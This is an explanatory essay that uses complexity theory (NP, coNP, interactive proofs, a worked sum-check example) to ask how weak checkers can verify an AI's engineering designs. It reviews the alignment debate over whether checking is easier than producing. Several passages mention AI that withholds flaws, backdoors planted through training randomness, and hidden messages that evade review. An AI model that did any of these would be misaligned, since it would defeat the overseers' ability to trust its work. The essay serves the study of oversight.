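# Complexity theory as a model of checking engineering designs, and where the model fails

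## What does it mean to say that checking a design is easier than producing it?

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by the resources, chiefly time, that a computer needs to solve them. It includes exact models of checking, in which a weak party must decide whether to accept an answer from a strong party it has no reason to trust. Engineers may come to face the same situation. Suppose an AI system submits a design for a railway bridge that no engineer could have produced. Someone must decide whether to build it, even though nobody on the client's side can retrace how the system arrived at the design.

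One hopeful argument is that the client's engineers need only check the design, not produce it, and that checking is easier. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives sudoku as an everyday example, since filling the grid takes many attempts but confirming a filled grid is trivial. He also names tasks where checking an answer takes longer than proposing one, and how widely the claim holds is disputed. Applying it to bridges first requires a definition of "checking".

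### Two kinds of checking

A specification states in writing what a design must do and under what conditions. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of the agency's systems engineering handbook, defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, taken one "shall" statement at a time. It defines validation as showing that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. The international standards in SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)* and *Validation (glossary)*, two entries in an online reference work for systems engineers, make the same distinction between building the system right and building the right system.

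NASA applies the terms to products, whether hardware or code, but much verification happens before a product exists. *Product Verification*, a later section of NASA's handbook, lists four methods: testing the product, inspecting it, demonstrating it in use, and analyzing a mathematical model of it. Engineers generally use analysis when they have no prototype. From here on, "design verification" means checking that a design meets its specification. For a bridge that exists only as a file, most of that work is analysis.

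A bridge design can pass verification and still fail validation. If the specification limits sag under a standing train but omits wind, a design can meet every requirement and still be unsuitable for a windy valley. The complexity models cover only verification. Each starts with a precise definition of a correct answer and has no step for checking whether that definition is a good one.

### P, NP and witnesses

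A decision problem is a yes-or-no question about any input of a given kind, such as whether a whole number is composite (the product of smaller whole numbers) or whether a truss has a design that weighs less than five tonnes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some constant k, it takes at most nᵏ + k steps on every input of length n. Stephen Cook (2022) uses this limit in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official description of the question for the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize. P is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm solves.

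Theorists use polynomial time as a rough approximation of "practical". A program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as polynomial, but Cook points out that nobody could ever run it on an input of length 10. He defends a narrower thesis, that *natural* problems have a practical algorithm exactly when they have a polynomial-time one.

NP is the class that matters for checking. A decision problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure R such that, for every input x,

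x is a yes-case ⇔ there is a string y, with |y| ≤ |x|ᵏ, for which R(x, y) accepts.

The string y is the witness, or certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm a "yes" quickly. For example, a skeptic could check that 8,633 is composite by trying one divisor after another, but with the witness 89 they need only one division, since 89 × 97 = 8,633. The prover supplies the witness, and the checker, or verifier, runs R. The definition does not limit the prover's power or assume that the prover is honest.

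The left-to-right direction of the double arrow is called completeness. If the claim is true, a suitable witness exists, and an honest prover who supplies it will convince the checker. The right-to-left direction is called soundness. If the claim is false, no string will make R accept, so even a clever, dishonest prover will fail. Soundness in NP is absolute, while other models of checking accept a false claim with some small probability, which lets them check a much wider range of claims.

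A problem can be in NP without being hard. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem alone can ignore the witness. For example, mathematicians eventually found a polynomial-time test for whether a number is composite, although finding its factors still seems infeasible for ordinary computers.

Formal mathematical proofs are witnesses too, and Cook notes that a computer can recognize a correct one in polynomial time. A very large example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed with the company's model Claude and released in November 2026. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the formal version runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which software can check a proof step by step. The Lean community certified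 the classical hypothesis within a day. Fields medalist James Maynard remarked that no human yet fully understands the argument, but the certification did not require anyone to. People would like to be able to check bridge designs in the same way.

### A truss with 10³⁰ possible designs

A truss is a frame of straight bars, called members, joined at their ends. Suppose the layout of a 30-member truss is fixed, and the designer only has to choose each member's thickness from a catalogue of 10 sizes. That leaves 10³⁰ possible designs.

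Write Aᵢ for the cross-sectional area of member i. Its weight is wᵢAᵢ, where wᵢ is the member's length times the density of steel. The truss also sags under its load, and the sag at the loaded joint is a sum with one term per member, cᵢ/Aᵢ. The number cᵢ combines the member's length, the stiffness of steel and the force that the member carries. If the truss has only just enough members to be rigid (engineers call it statically determinate), the forces follow from the balance of loads alone. They do not change when the sizes change, so an engineer can compute every cᵢ once and treat it as a constant. The specification has two lines:

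w₁A₁ + … + w₃₀A₃₀ ≤ W  (weight)

c₁/A₁ + … + c₃₀/A₃₀ ≤ D  (deflection)

A thicker member weighs more and stretches less, so the two limits pull against each other.

Suppose a prover claims that a design within both limits exists, and hands over a list of 30 catalogue sizes. The checker looks up the areas, then does 30 multiplications and 29 additions for the weight, 30 divisions and 29 additions for the deflection, and two comparisons. These 120 operations would take an evening at most with pencil and paper. How the prover found the list doesn't affect the result. In NP terms, the submitted design is the witness, and the claim it supports is that the specification can be met. The client cares whether *this* design complies, which is what the procedure R checks.

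Finding the list by trying every possible design would take a computer about 32 trillion years, even at a billion designs per second. The task is a form of the multiple-choice knapsack problem, which requires picking exactly one item from each of several groups so that the total weight stays within a limit and the total value reaches a target. Here each member is a group, each catalogue size is an item, and an item's value is the reduction in sag it provides.

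A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. Three rods, of lengths 3, 5 and 6, hang end to end from a ceiling with a load at the bottom. Each rod can be thin or thick, and a thick rod has twice the cross-sectional area of a thin one. In suitable units, a thin rod's weight equals its length, and its stretch is twice its length. A thick rod weighs twice as much and stretches half as much. Replacing a thin rod with a thick one therefore increases the total weight by the rod's length and reduces the total stretch by the same amount.

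| Thick rods | Weight | Stretch |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 17 | 25 |
| 5 | 19 | 23 |
| 6 | 20 | 22 |
| 3 and 5 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 and 6 | 23 | 19 |
| 5 and 6 | 25 | 17 |
| all | 28 | 14 |

If the limits are W = 22 and D = 20, the thick rods must have a combined length of at most 8 to stay within the weight limit and at least 8 to stay within the stretch limit. The designer therefore has to find rods whose lengths add up to exactly 8, such as 3 and 5. With W = 21 and D = 21, the lengths must add up to exactly 7, and no combination of rods does.

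The same construction works for any number of rods, so any case of Subset Sum can be turned into a sizing question. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given set of whole numbers add up to a target. Cook lists it among the NP-complete problems. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Since Subset Sum translates into sizing rods, and a column of rods is the simplest kind of truss, truss sizing is NP-complete too. This is still true with ten sizes instead of two, because the other eight can be so thick that a single rod of any of those sizes would exceed the weight limit.

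*The complexity of procedures for determining minimum weight trusses* (Yates, Templeman and Boffey, 1982) shows that finding the lightest truss when members come only in commercially available gauges is equivalent, even in simple cases, to a large number of notoriously intractable problems. It also shows that finding a design within a set number of kilograms of the lightest is no easier. A scaling argument explains why this is true for the rods. If a method always came within 5 units of the minimum, it could be run on the same problem with every weight multiplied by 10. With whole-number weights, any two designs of different weight would then be at least 10 units apart, so the method would have to return the exact answer.

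A designer with a fast way to decide whether a compliant truss exists could also construct one quickly. The designer would try each size for the first member, ask whether the other members can still be chosen to make the truss compliant, keep a size that works, and move on to the next member. This takes at most 300 questions for 30 members. For any NP-complete problem, a solution can be found quickly if and only if there is a fast way to decide whether one exists.

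### What NP-completeness leaves open

These results don't make producing a truss hopeless. The running times in the definitions are worst-case times, the longest that an algorithm takes on any input of a given length. The theory also applies to families of problems that grow without limit, so it can't tell us how hard it is to design one truss with 30 members.

A laptop can size the truss above in well under a second using dynamic programming. Suppose the weight limit is 5,000 kg and each member's weight is rounded up to a whole kilogram. For each i from 1 to 30 and each whole-kilogram weight m up to 5,000, the method fills in a table entry f(i, m), the smallest deflection that the first i members can contribute with a combined weight of at most m. To find f(i, m), it tries each of the ten sizes for member i, subtracts that size's weight from m, looks up the smallest deflection of the first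 i − 1 members within the remaining weight, adds cᵢ/Aᵢ, and keeps the smallest result. The table takes about 30 × 5,000 × 10 = 1.5 million such steps. Rounding adds less than 1 kg per member, so the lightest design found is within 30 kg of the true minimum, or 0.6 percent of the limit.

This does not contradict NP-completeness. The table's length grows with the number W, and so exponentially with the number of digits needed to write W in the input. If every weight had to be exact to thirty digits, the table would be as impractical as trying all 10³⁰ designs. Hard cases of Subset Sum need numbers that long, which steel catalogues do not contain. So at realistic sizes, the standard example of a design that is hard to find and easy to check is actually easy to find.

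Many real trusses have more members than rigidity requires, so the force in each member depends on the thickness of all the others. The values cᵢ are then no longer constant, and the table no longer works. Checking also gets slightly harder, because the checker has to solve a set of simultaneous equations, but it still takes polynomial time. *Discrete Sizing of Trusses for Optimal Geometry* treats a 25-member truss built from standard steel angles, with limits on buckling, on the stress in each member and on the movement of the joints, under several loading conditions. Every added limit lengthens the check and may make the search harder or easier.

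A second gap is that checking a design does not show that no better one exists. A truss that weighs W is a witness that W is achievable, but it does not show whether a lighter truss would work. In the table of rods, anyone can confirm that 22 units is enough to keep the stretch within 21. Confirming that nothing lighter will do means going through the other rows, and each added rod doubles the number of rows. Questions like this, whose "no" answers have short witnesses, form a class called coNP. Cook reports that theorists do not expect the complements of NP-complete problems to have short witnesses for "yes".

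Partial evidence can still be easy to check. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weight multiplied by the deflection is at least (√(w₁c₁) + √(w₂c₂) + …)² for any choice of areas. This bound is 392 for the three rods, so a column that stretches by at most 21 must weigh at least 392/21, or about 18.7. A checker can confirm this in a minute. If the rods came in every possible thickness, some design would weigh exactly that much and the bound would settle the question. That version of the problem belongs to convex optimization, which John D. Cook notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* produces such certificates of optimality. With only two sizes available, somebody must still search for designs that weigh between 18.7 and 22.

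Closing a gap like that can take far longer than finding the answer. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. By June, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts, researchers had shown that no route could be shorter than 855,528. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by one computer, to close the remaining 69-unit gap and prove that Helsgaun's route was the shortest. A client who asks for the lightest possible bridge may likewise be setting a requirement that nobody can check, but can avoid the problem by asking for a weight of at most W.

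Nobody has proved that solving is ever harder than checking under these definitions. This question, whether P equals NP, was still open at the start of December 2026. Most theorists believe that the classes differ. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that they differ at 96 percent in November, after AI companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. A claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, leaves the question open. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it also yields nothing new for Subset Sum.

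A proof that P equals NP, or that it doesn't, might change little in a design office. Lance Fortnow observes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and that software could handle the cases people care about well even if P ≠ NP. The question matters even less for oversight, because the client depends on the existence of R, and the 120 operations catch a bad truss whether or not good trusses are hard to find. If P did equal NP in some practical way, engineers could produce more of their own designs, and the check on everyone else's would be as sound as before.

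### Three assumptions

Cook mentions the design of airplane wings among the things that a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would transform, but he says the benefit depends on the extent to which someone can find an efficient algorithm for recognizing a good wing. The algorithm for recognizing a good truss was two lines of arithmetic. Extending the guarantee from the truss to the railway bridge requires three assumptions about the bridge.

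One is a fixed specification. The load, the catalogue, W and D were settled before the prover began, and soundness protects the checker only against false claims about those numbers. Specifications can be wrong even in mathematics. Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that people may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the software certifies a proof of something they didn't intend. For the Riemann hypothesis, two independent tools compared the theorem with the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, but no such library holds a correct statement of what a town wants from its bridge.

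The check must also take a reasonable amount of time and money. The truss needed only 120 operations because someone had already reduced the behavior of steel to thirty reliable constants. When no such simplification exists, engineers simulate or test, and a single step of the checking algorithm may take a week on a test rig. NASA describes testing as the most resource-intensive way to verify a product and warns that verification can add significantly to a project's cost and schedule.

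The remaining assumption is that there is a definite accept condition, a rule that turns the checker's findings into a yes or a no. Under procedure R, a truss that sags by exactly D passes and one that sags slightly more fails, regardless of its other merits. NASA also wants acceptance criteria for every requirement before verification starts. Its process also allows waivers, through which a project that has missed a requirement can ask for relief from it or a change to its wording.

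## Can producing a design be easier than checking it?

The truss was a convenient case because checking it took 120 operations however hard the design was to find. Some AI researchers, including Jan Leike, believe that checking a solution is easier than producing one in most fields. Leike worked at OpenAI on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), he proposed that AI systems do alignment research while people evaluate the results. This saves effort only if evaluating research takes less work than doing it. He argued that it usually does. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a football match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

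Leike also estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet he reports that separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. But even two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time, because both would reject most of them. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

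Leike names some exceptions. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some encrypted data contains one. Wei adds that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. A bridge client would have the same trouble checking a maker's promise that a new paint will prevent rust for 50 years. Leike and Wei treat such cases as exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than producing, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that the rule comes from a biased sample of problems.

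### Programs that halt

Wentworth's example is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. One is easy to write, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do. But no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose some program H always gave the right answer. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and runs H to check whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, it therefore halts exactly when H's output is that it won't, so H is wrong about D.

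Wentworth thinks that people overlook such cases because their intuitions come from NP, which by definition contains only problems with a quick check. The claim that checking is easier than producing within NP is therefore close to circular. He suspects that everyday experience has the same bias, since people prefer to outsource work that they can judge. AI may strengthen the bias. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, AI systems will build their best record on tasks that are easy to check, and that record will be weak evidence about other tasks.

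Commenters on Wentworth's post gave examples where checking is possible in principle but far too slow. One example involves semiprimes, which are products of two primes, such as 8,633. A laptop can find two 300-digit primes and multiply them within seconds. Nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to confirm that the result is a semiprime, because that seems to require factoring it.

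The other example uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a short string that looks random. Computing the string is easy, but working back from it to the input is infeasible. The producer picks a random prime of at most 60 digits and publishes its 256-bit hash. The checker has to decide whether a given string is the hash of such a prime. About 7 × 10⁵⁷ primes are that small, and the only known approach is to try them. Without the limit on digits, nearly every string would be the hash of some prime, and the checker could answer yes without searching. Another commenter explained why the producer's choice has to be random. If the producer followed a simple fixed recipe, the checker could rerun it and compare the results, but each random bit doubles the number of possible outputs.

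In all these examples the producer is free to choose what to produce. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026), a survey without experiments, describes the same pattern in formal grammars, the systems of rules that define programming languages. Applying the rules at random produces a valid string in a number of steps proportional to the length of the derivation, whereas a standard method for recognizing a string of n symbols takes about n³ steps. The survey attributes the gap to the fact that a generator can pick an easy string, while a recognizer must handle any string it is given. If the generator must also satisfy constraints, its task can become NP-hard.

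A client's specification imposes such constraints, since clients want programs that do more than halt. A program that must also control a railway signal is much harder to write, so the halting example no longer shows whether writing or checking takes more work.

### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth had described a kind of checking that clients don't need. He compared the halting problem to a request for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall. A producer can easily make a 12-inch pile. Confirming that a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall", but a client who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, a client who asks for a program that halts might receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. The client can tell the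 producer to try again.

This reply gives up some completeness to keep soundness. A bridge client could use a rough calculation and reject any truss whose estimated sag comes within 20 percent of the limit. Some of the rejected trusses would comply, and the producer would have to use more steel to get a design accepted. Rejecting every design would also keep soundness, but no bridge would ever be approved. The strategy therefore works only if the client can check some of the good designs, and engineers often restrict themselves to designs that can be checked.

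It also needs clients to know when they can't judge the work. A commenter on Wentworth's later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), divides hard-to-check work into work that reviewers know they are unsure about and work that they feel sure about but have overlooked something in. Reviewers send back only the first kind. The commenter expects the second to be rare with a good reviewer. Wentworth had already argued that an adversary would search for the second kind, looking for cases that fool both the checking procedure and the person using it.

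Christiano accepted that a subtle trick could make a program halt even though it obviously seems to run forever. Leike similarly concedes that someone who controls only the randomness used in training an AI model can plant a backdoor in it, and that a reviewer who doesn't know this will miss the flaw in malicious training code. Reviewers who suspect sabotage can't safely run the code to see what it does, and Leike says that rewriting it from scratch might then be easier than finding the flaw. So it is least certain that checking a design is easier than producing one when the client has strong reason to distrust the producer.

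### Asking for a proof

Another commenter objected that Wentworth's producer had left out the witness, which here would be a proof that the program halts. No computer would last long enough to finish a loop that counts to 10¹⁰⁰, but we can prove in two lines that the loop halts, because the counter rises by one on each pass and the loop ends when the counter reaches 10¹⁰⁰. For the semiprime, the witness is the pair of factors, and the checker tests that each is prime, which is fast, and multiplies them. For the hash, the witness is the prime itself. The producers already have these witnesses because they used them to make the numbers.

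Someone who arrives at a design by trial and error may know only that it passed the trials. A client can sometimes prepare an easier check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a set of test cases for a programming problem, both of which require someone to work out beforehand what a correct result looks like.

A more formal reply is that checking can never be harder than finding if the parties may use any valid method of proof, because the checker can ignore the witness and run any algorithm that finds a proof whenever one exists.

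The argument is correct, but it is little help to a bridge client. A client who could run such an algorithm could have designed the bridge themselves. Also, the argument is about whether any compliant design exists, not whether the submitted one complies.

The dispute runs together three questions, and the answers can be very different.

| Claim | Can one method check any instance? | Can someone check this instance? | Can someone check this instance with a proof attached? |
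|---|---|---|---|
| This program halts | No | Trivially for some programs, while others encode unsolved problems | Yes, by reading the proof line by line |
| This number is a semiprime | Only slowly, if the number is very large | Quickly, if one factor is small | Yes, with two primality tests and a multiplication |
| This string is the hash of a 60-digit prime | Only by an infeasible search | Only if the prime is easy to guess | Yes, with one primality test and one hash |
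| This truss meets its two limits | Yes, in 120 operations | Yes, in 120 operations | It needs no proof beyond the design |

Even a client with only one bridge design to approve needs a method that never accepts a bad design, because an untrusted prover chooses which design the client sees. The method can fail to recognize some good designs, which makes it easier to devise than one that gives the right verdict on every design. If we ignore the prover's choice, the second or third answer seems to be enough for a single design. One commenter made a similar point about the halting problem, which is never undecidable for a single program because either "print yes" or "print no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which.

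### Confirming one flaw, ruling out all flaws

Christiano also argues that a flaw is easy to confirm once somebody points it out. He grants that secure software is hard to check, because an attacker can hide a single weakness anywhere, so a defender has to search everything. But a second AI system could do the searching, and the client would only have to judge its findings. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) describes a language model that identifies the faulty line of code and the input that triggers the fault. A reviewer can confirm this with much less work than it would take to find the fault.

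In complexity terms, the input is a short witness that the code has a flaw. For a bridge, the witness could be a position of the train that overloads one member. But the claim that a design has *no* flaws, like the claim that no lighter truss exists, belongs with the coNP questions and may have no short witness. One commenter says the same of the claim that a plan contains no hidden message, since seeing the plan doesn't make the claim easy to confirm.

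Another commenter asked Christiano how the process would end. The AI reports a flaw, the client fixes it, and the AI reports the next one. When the reports stop, the design may be sound, or the AI may have missed or withheld the remaining flaws. The commenter added that two flaws can be easy to fix separately but very hard to fix together, like sag and weight in a truss. Leike also acknowledges that the assistant might not find every bug.

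Christiano asked for a counterexample, a real software vulnerability that people struggle to recognize even after someone has explained it. He had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognize the tricks quickly when shown them. Earlier experiments with human debaters had produced obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can locate and are a possible counterexample outside software.

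Wentworth answered that the lack of examples proves little, because people would mostly fail to notice such flaws even if they were common. He cited the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence, since it suggests that ordinary people often can't tell when one lawyer has exposed an error in another's case. A commenter replied that jurors may misunderstand the legal criteria or ignore them.

Christiano suggested ways to work around the missing record. Researchers could check whether there are flaws that take one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred. In software, they could settle a disputed vulnerability by having someone attack the system. These are good tests of whether people can confirm a flaw that somebody has found, but they don't measure how many flaws nobody finds. The contest doesn't measure that either, because its entrants explain their own tricks.

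How much this matters depends on how much assurance the client needs. Wentworth argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every error. If a missed error carried a death sentence, he wrote, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under that penalty nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. That standard suits work that people can correct later. A railway bridge carries trains from the day it opens, so its client needs a review that comes closer to catching every error.

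### Choosing a refrigerator

In his 2024 post, Wentworth restated his case with household goods. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his home, he would find it worse than it could have been, in ways he hadn't noticed when he bought it. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop, and its owner may realize only much later that a sore neck comes from the position of the chair, desk and screen.

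One commenter objected that this shows only that checking is hard. The disputed claim was that checking is *easier than producing*, and a shopper who overlooks a refrigerator's faults would still find it much harder to build a better one. Other commenters doubted that Christiano had ever held the stronger view that checking is easy. Wentworth responded that buyers can safely outsource whatever they can check, so the properties they can't check become the main obstacle. In his view, one such property is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it.

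He also argued that most real problems lie outside NP. He couldn't write down a formal test for whether a refrigerator was the best one for him by his long-term values. If an AI system gave him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions about those values were correct.

A commenter replied that this stretches the word "problem". Complexity theory deals with exactly stated problems. One example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true, which theorists believe is harder than anything in NP. A programmer can still describe a method for it, which is to try every assignment and count those that work, though this may take longer than anyone can wait. Nobody can describe any method, fast or slow, for choosing the best refrigerator. If the shopper had a formula that quickly scored each refrigerator, the problem would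 be in P, since a computer could score them all and pick the best.

The refrigerator is hard to check because its buyer has no written criterion, and more computing power wouldn't supply one. A proof wouldn't help either, because it can only show that a design meets stated criteria. A town choosing a bridge may have the same problem.

Another of Wentworth's examples is hard for a third reason. A hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does, and the product fails. The worker who made one connector can't tell whether it was at fault, even if the criterion for a good connector is clear, because any part could have caused the failure.

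### Measurements on language models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested whether language models are better at checking mathematics than doing it. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from recent olympiads. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 solutions. The experts marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake or relied on an earlier one, and found 1,080 correct steps and 780 wrong ones. The team then had 29 models grade the same steps.

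Each of the three models that had written solutions also graded its own, which allows a direct comparison of solving and checking. The solve rate is the share of steps the model got right, and the verification rate is the share on which its grade matched the experts'. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that passed every step without reading it would match the experts on all the correct steps and no others, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. A model that graded only slightly better than that would seem better at checking than at solving.

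A more demanding score averages a model's accuracy on correct steps with its accuracy on faulty ones, so a model that passes every step scores 50 percent. GPT-5 came first with 86.5 percent, while the older GPT-4.1 scored 56.2 percent. Combined with a second average the team published, this score implies that GPT-4.1 passed about 98 percent of the correct steps and about 86 percent of the faulty ones. Weak graders generally accepted nearly every step. Models that were better at solving hard problems tended to rank higher as graders, so the team suggested that checking may require a certain level of solving skill.

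In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues found the two abilities much closer together. On two sets of exam questions, they compared models' accuracy at answering unaided with their accuracy at judging proposed answers. The accuracies were similar, and smaller models were worse at judging. But a model got credit for judging only if it accepted the right option and rejected all the wrong ones. With ten options, a model that judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would earn credit on only 60 percent of the questions. This scoring rule made checking look harder, the opposite effect to that of the comparison in *Hard2Verify*.

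Chandak and colleagues also explain why the relative difficulty of producing and checking an answer varies from task to task. If a fraction p of all possible answers is correct, someone who guesses at random and checks each guess needs 1/p guesses on average. A correct answer is therefore easy to produce when p is large. Checking may still be hard, because it can require finding the exact boundary between correct and incorrect answers. For the three rods in a column, a weight limit of 28 would let the designer make every rod thick without calculating anything. The check would be as short as before because the rule for a good column is simple.

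Overseeing a superhuman designer would mean checking the work of a system far more capable than the checker. The nearest evidence in *Hard2Verify* comes from three models that are now more than a year old. Claude Sonnet 4 was the weakest solver, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, and all three models caught its errors most easily. As a grader, it failed to identify the errors in the stronger models' solutions.

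## How can a weak checker verify a computation too long to repeat?

The models in *Hard2Verify* had only a finished text to grade. In the mid-1980s, theorists began to study a checker that can also ask the prover randomly chosen questions. Such a checker can confirm claims for which nobody knows a short witness, including claims that no flaw exists.

### Questions the prover cannot predict

Suppose a prover claims that two truss layouts, each with 30 joints, are different structures, meaning that no renaming of the joints turns one into the other. Trying every renaming would take about 10³² attempts, and nobody knows of a form of short written proof that works for every such claim. But the checker can secretly toss a coin to choose one of the layouts, randomly rename the joints in a copy of it, and ask the prover which layout the copy came from. A capable prover can always tell if the layouts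 differ, but can only guess if they are the same structure, because the copy could equally well have come from either. If the claim is false, the probability that the prover answers 20 such questions correctly is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

This exchange is an interactive proof. Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, define it for a checker that runs in polynomial time and can toss coins. An honest prover must convince the checker of a true claim with probability at least 2/3, and no prover may convince it of a false one with probability above 1/3. The exact fractions don't matter much, because repeating the exchange and taking the majority verdict can make the chance of error as small as needed. IP is the class of problems that have such proofs.

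Theorists had generally expected IP to be little larger than NP, and doubted that it contained the hardest problems in coNP, the class of claims such as "no lighter truss exists". Two results in December 1989 changed their minds. According to *Lecture Notes 22*, a set of university course notes, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan announced on December 13 that one prover can convince a checker of the answer to any counting problem in a large class, which covers everything in coNP. On December 26, Adi Shamir extended the result to PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

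Shamir's theorem is written IP = PSPACE. One half is easy to prove, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through every possible conversation in turn, reusing the same memory, and so find out how often the best possible prover would succeed. The other half relies on the sum-check protocol, which is short enough to carry out by hand.

### Counting the faults that defeat an interlock

Suppose the railway bridge has a span that lifts for ships, and an interlock that holds trains back while the span is up. A relay connects the interlock to a main sensor. If the relay fails, it connects the interlock to a backup sensor instead. Let x₁ be 1 if the relay has failed and 0 if it works, and define x₂ and x₃ in the same way for the main and backup sensors. Faults defeat the interlock when the sensor it is connected to has failed, which happens when

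(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃)

is true. That is the case for 4 of the 8 combinations. Anyone can list eight combinations, but an interlock with 100 components has about 1.3 × 10³⁰, roughly as many as the truss had designs. The checker wants to confirm a prover's count without going through the list.

The parties first turn the formula into a polynomial, a step that Wu, in *The sum-check protocol*, calls arithmetization. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "and" becomes multiplication. The result is

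g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₁ + x₁x₃).

When every input is 0 or 1, g equals 1 if the faults defeat the interlock and 0 if they don't, so the count is the sum of g over the eight combinations. Unlike the formula, g also has a value when an input is 10 or 57, and the protocol depends on this. Lund and colleagues first devised their method for a different problem, counting the ways N boys and N girls can pair off when only some pairs are allowed. They credit the version for formulas to Babai and Fortnow and to Shamir.

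The arithmetic below is modulo 101, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 101. For example, 114 and −88 both become 13. The prover claims that the count is 4.

In round 1 the prover leaves x₁ as an unknown z, adds up g over the four settings of x₂ and x₃, and sends the resulting polynomial, 2 + z − z². The checker substitutes z = 0 and z = 1, gets 2 each time, and confirms that the two values add up to the claimed 4. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, and computes 2 + 10 − 100, which is 13 modulo 101. The prover must now prove a new claim, that the values of g add up to 13 when x₁ is fixed at 10 and x₂ and x₃ still run over 0 and 1.

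In round 2 the prover leaves x₂ as the unknown, sums over x₃ and sends 21 + 72z. The values at 0 and 1 are 21 and 93, which add up to 114, or 13 modulo 101, as required. The checker picks z = 5 and gets 78. In round 3 the prover sends 12 + 54z, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 78. The checker picks z = 20 and gets 82.

No sums remain, so the checker can finish alone. It substitutes its three random numbers into g and gets (10 + 5 − 50)(1 − 10 + 200) = −35 × 191 = −6,685, which is 82 modulo 101. The values match, so the checker accepts.

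Suppose the prover claims a count of 3 to make the interlock look safer. Sending the true polynomial for round 1 would reveal that the claim is false, because that polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The prover has to send a different one, such as 2 − z, whose values add up to 3. The table shows what happens next, using the same random numbers as before.

| Round | True polynomial | False polynomial | Random number | True value | False value |
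|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + z − z² | 2 − z | 10 | 13 | 93 |
| 2 | 21 + 72z | 21 + 51z | 5 | 78 | 74 |
| 3 | 12 + 54z | 12 + 50z | 20 | 82 | 2 |

Each false polynomial passes the addition test but leaves the prover with another false value to justify. At the end, the prover has committed to the value 2, but the checker computes 82 and rejects the claim.

A lying prover escapes detection only if the checker happens to pick a number at which the true and false polynomials agree. The claim it must defend from then on is true, so it can answer honestly. Two different polynomials of degree d, where d is the highest power of z, agree at no more than d numbers modulo a prime. In round 1 the degree is 2, so at most 2 of the 101 possible choices let the prover escape (here, 0 and 2). In rounds 2 and 3 the degree is 1, so at most one choice does. The checker therefore accepts a false count with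 probability at most 2/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 4/101, or about 4 percent, whatever strategy the prover uses.

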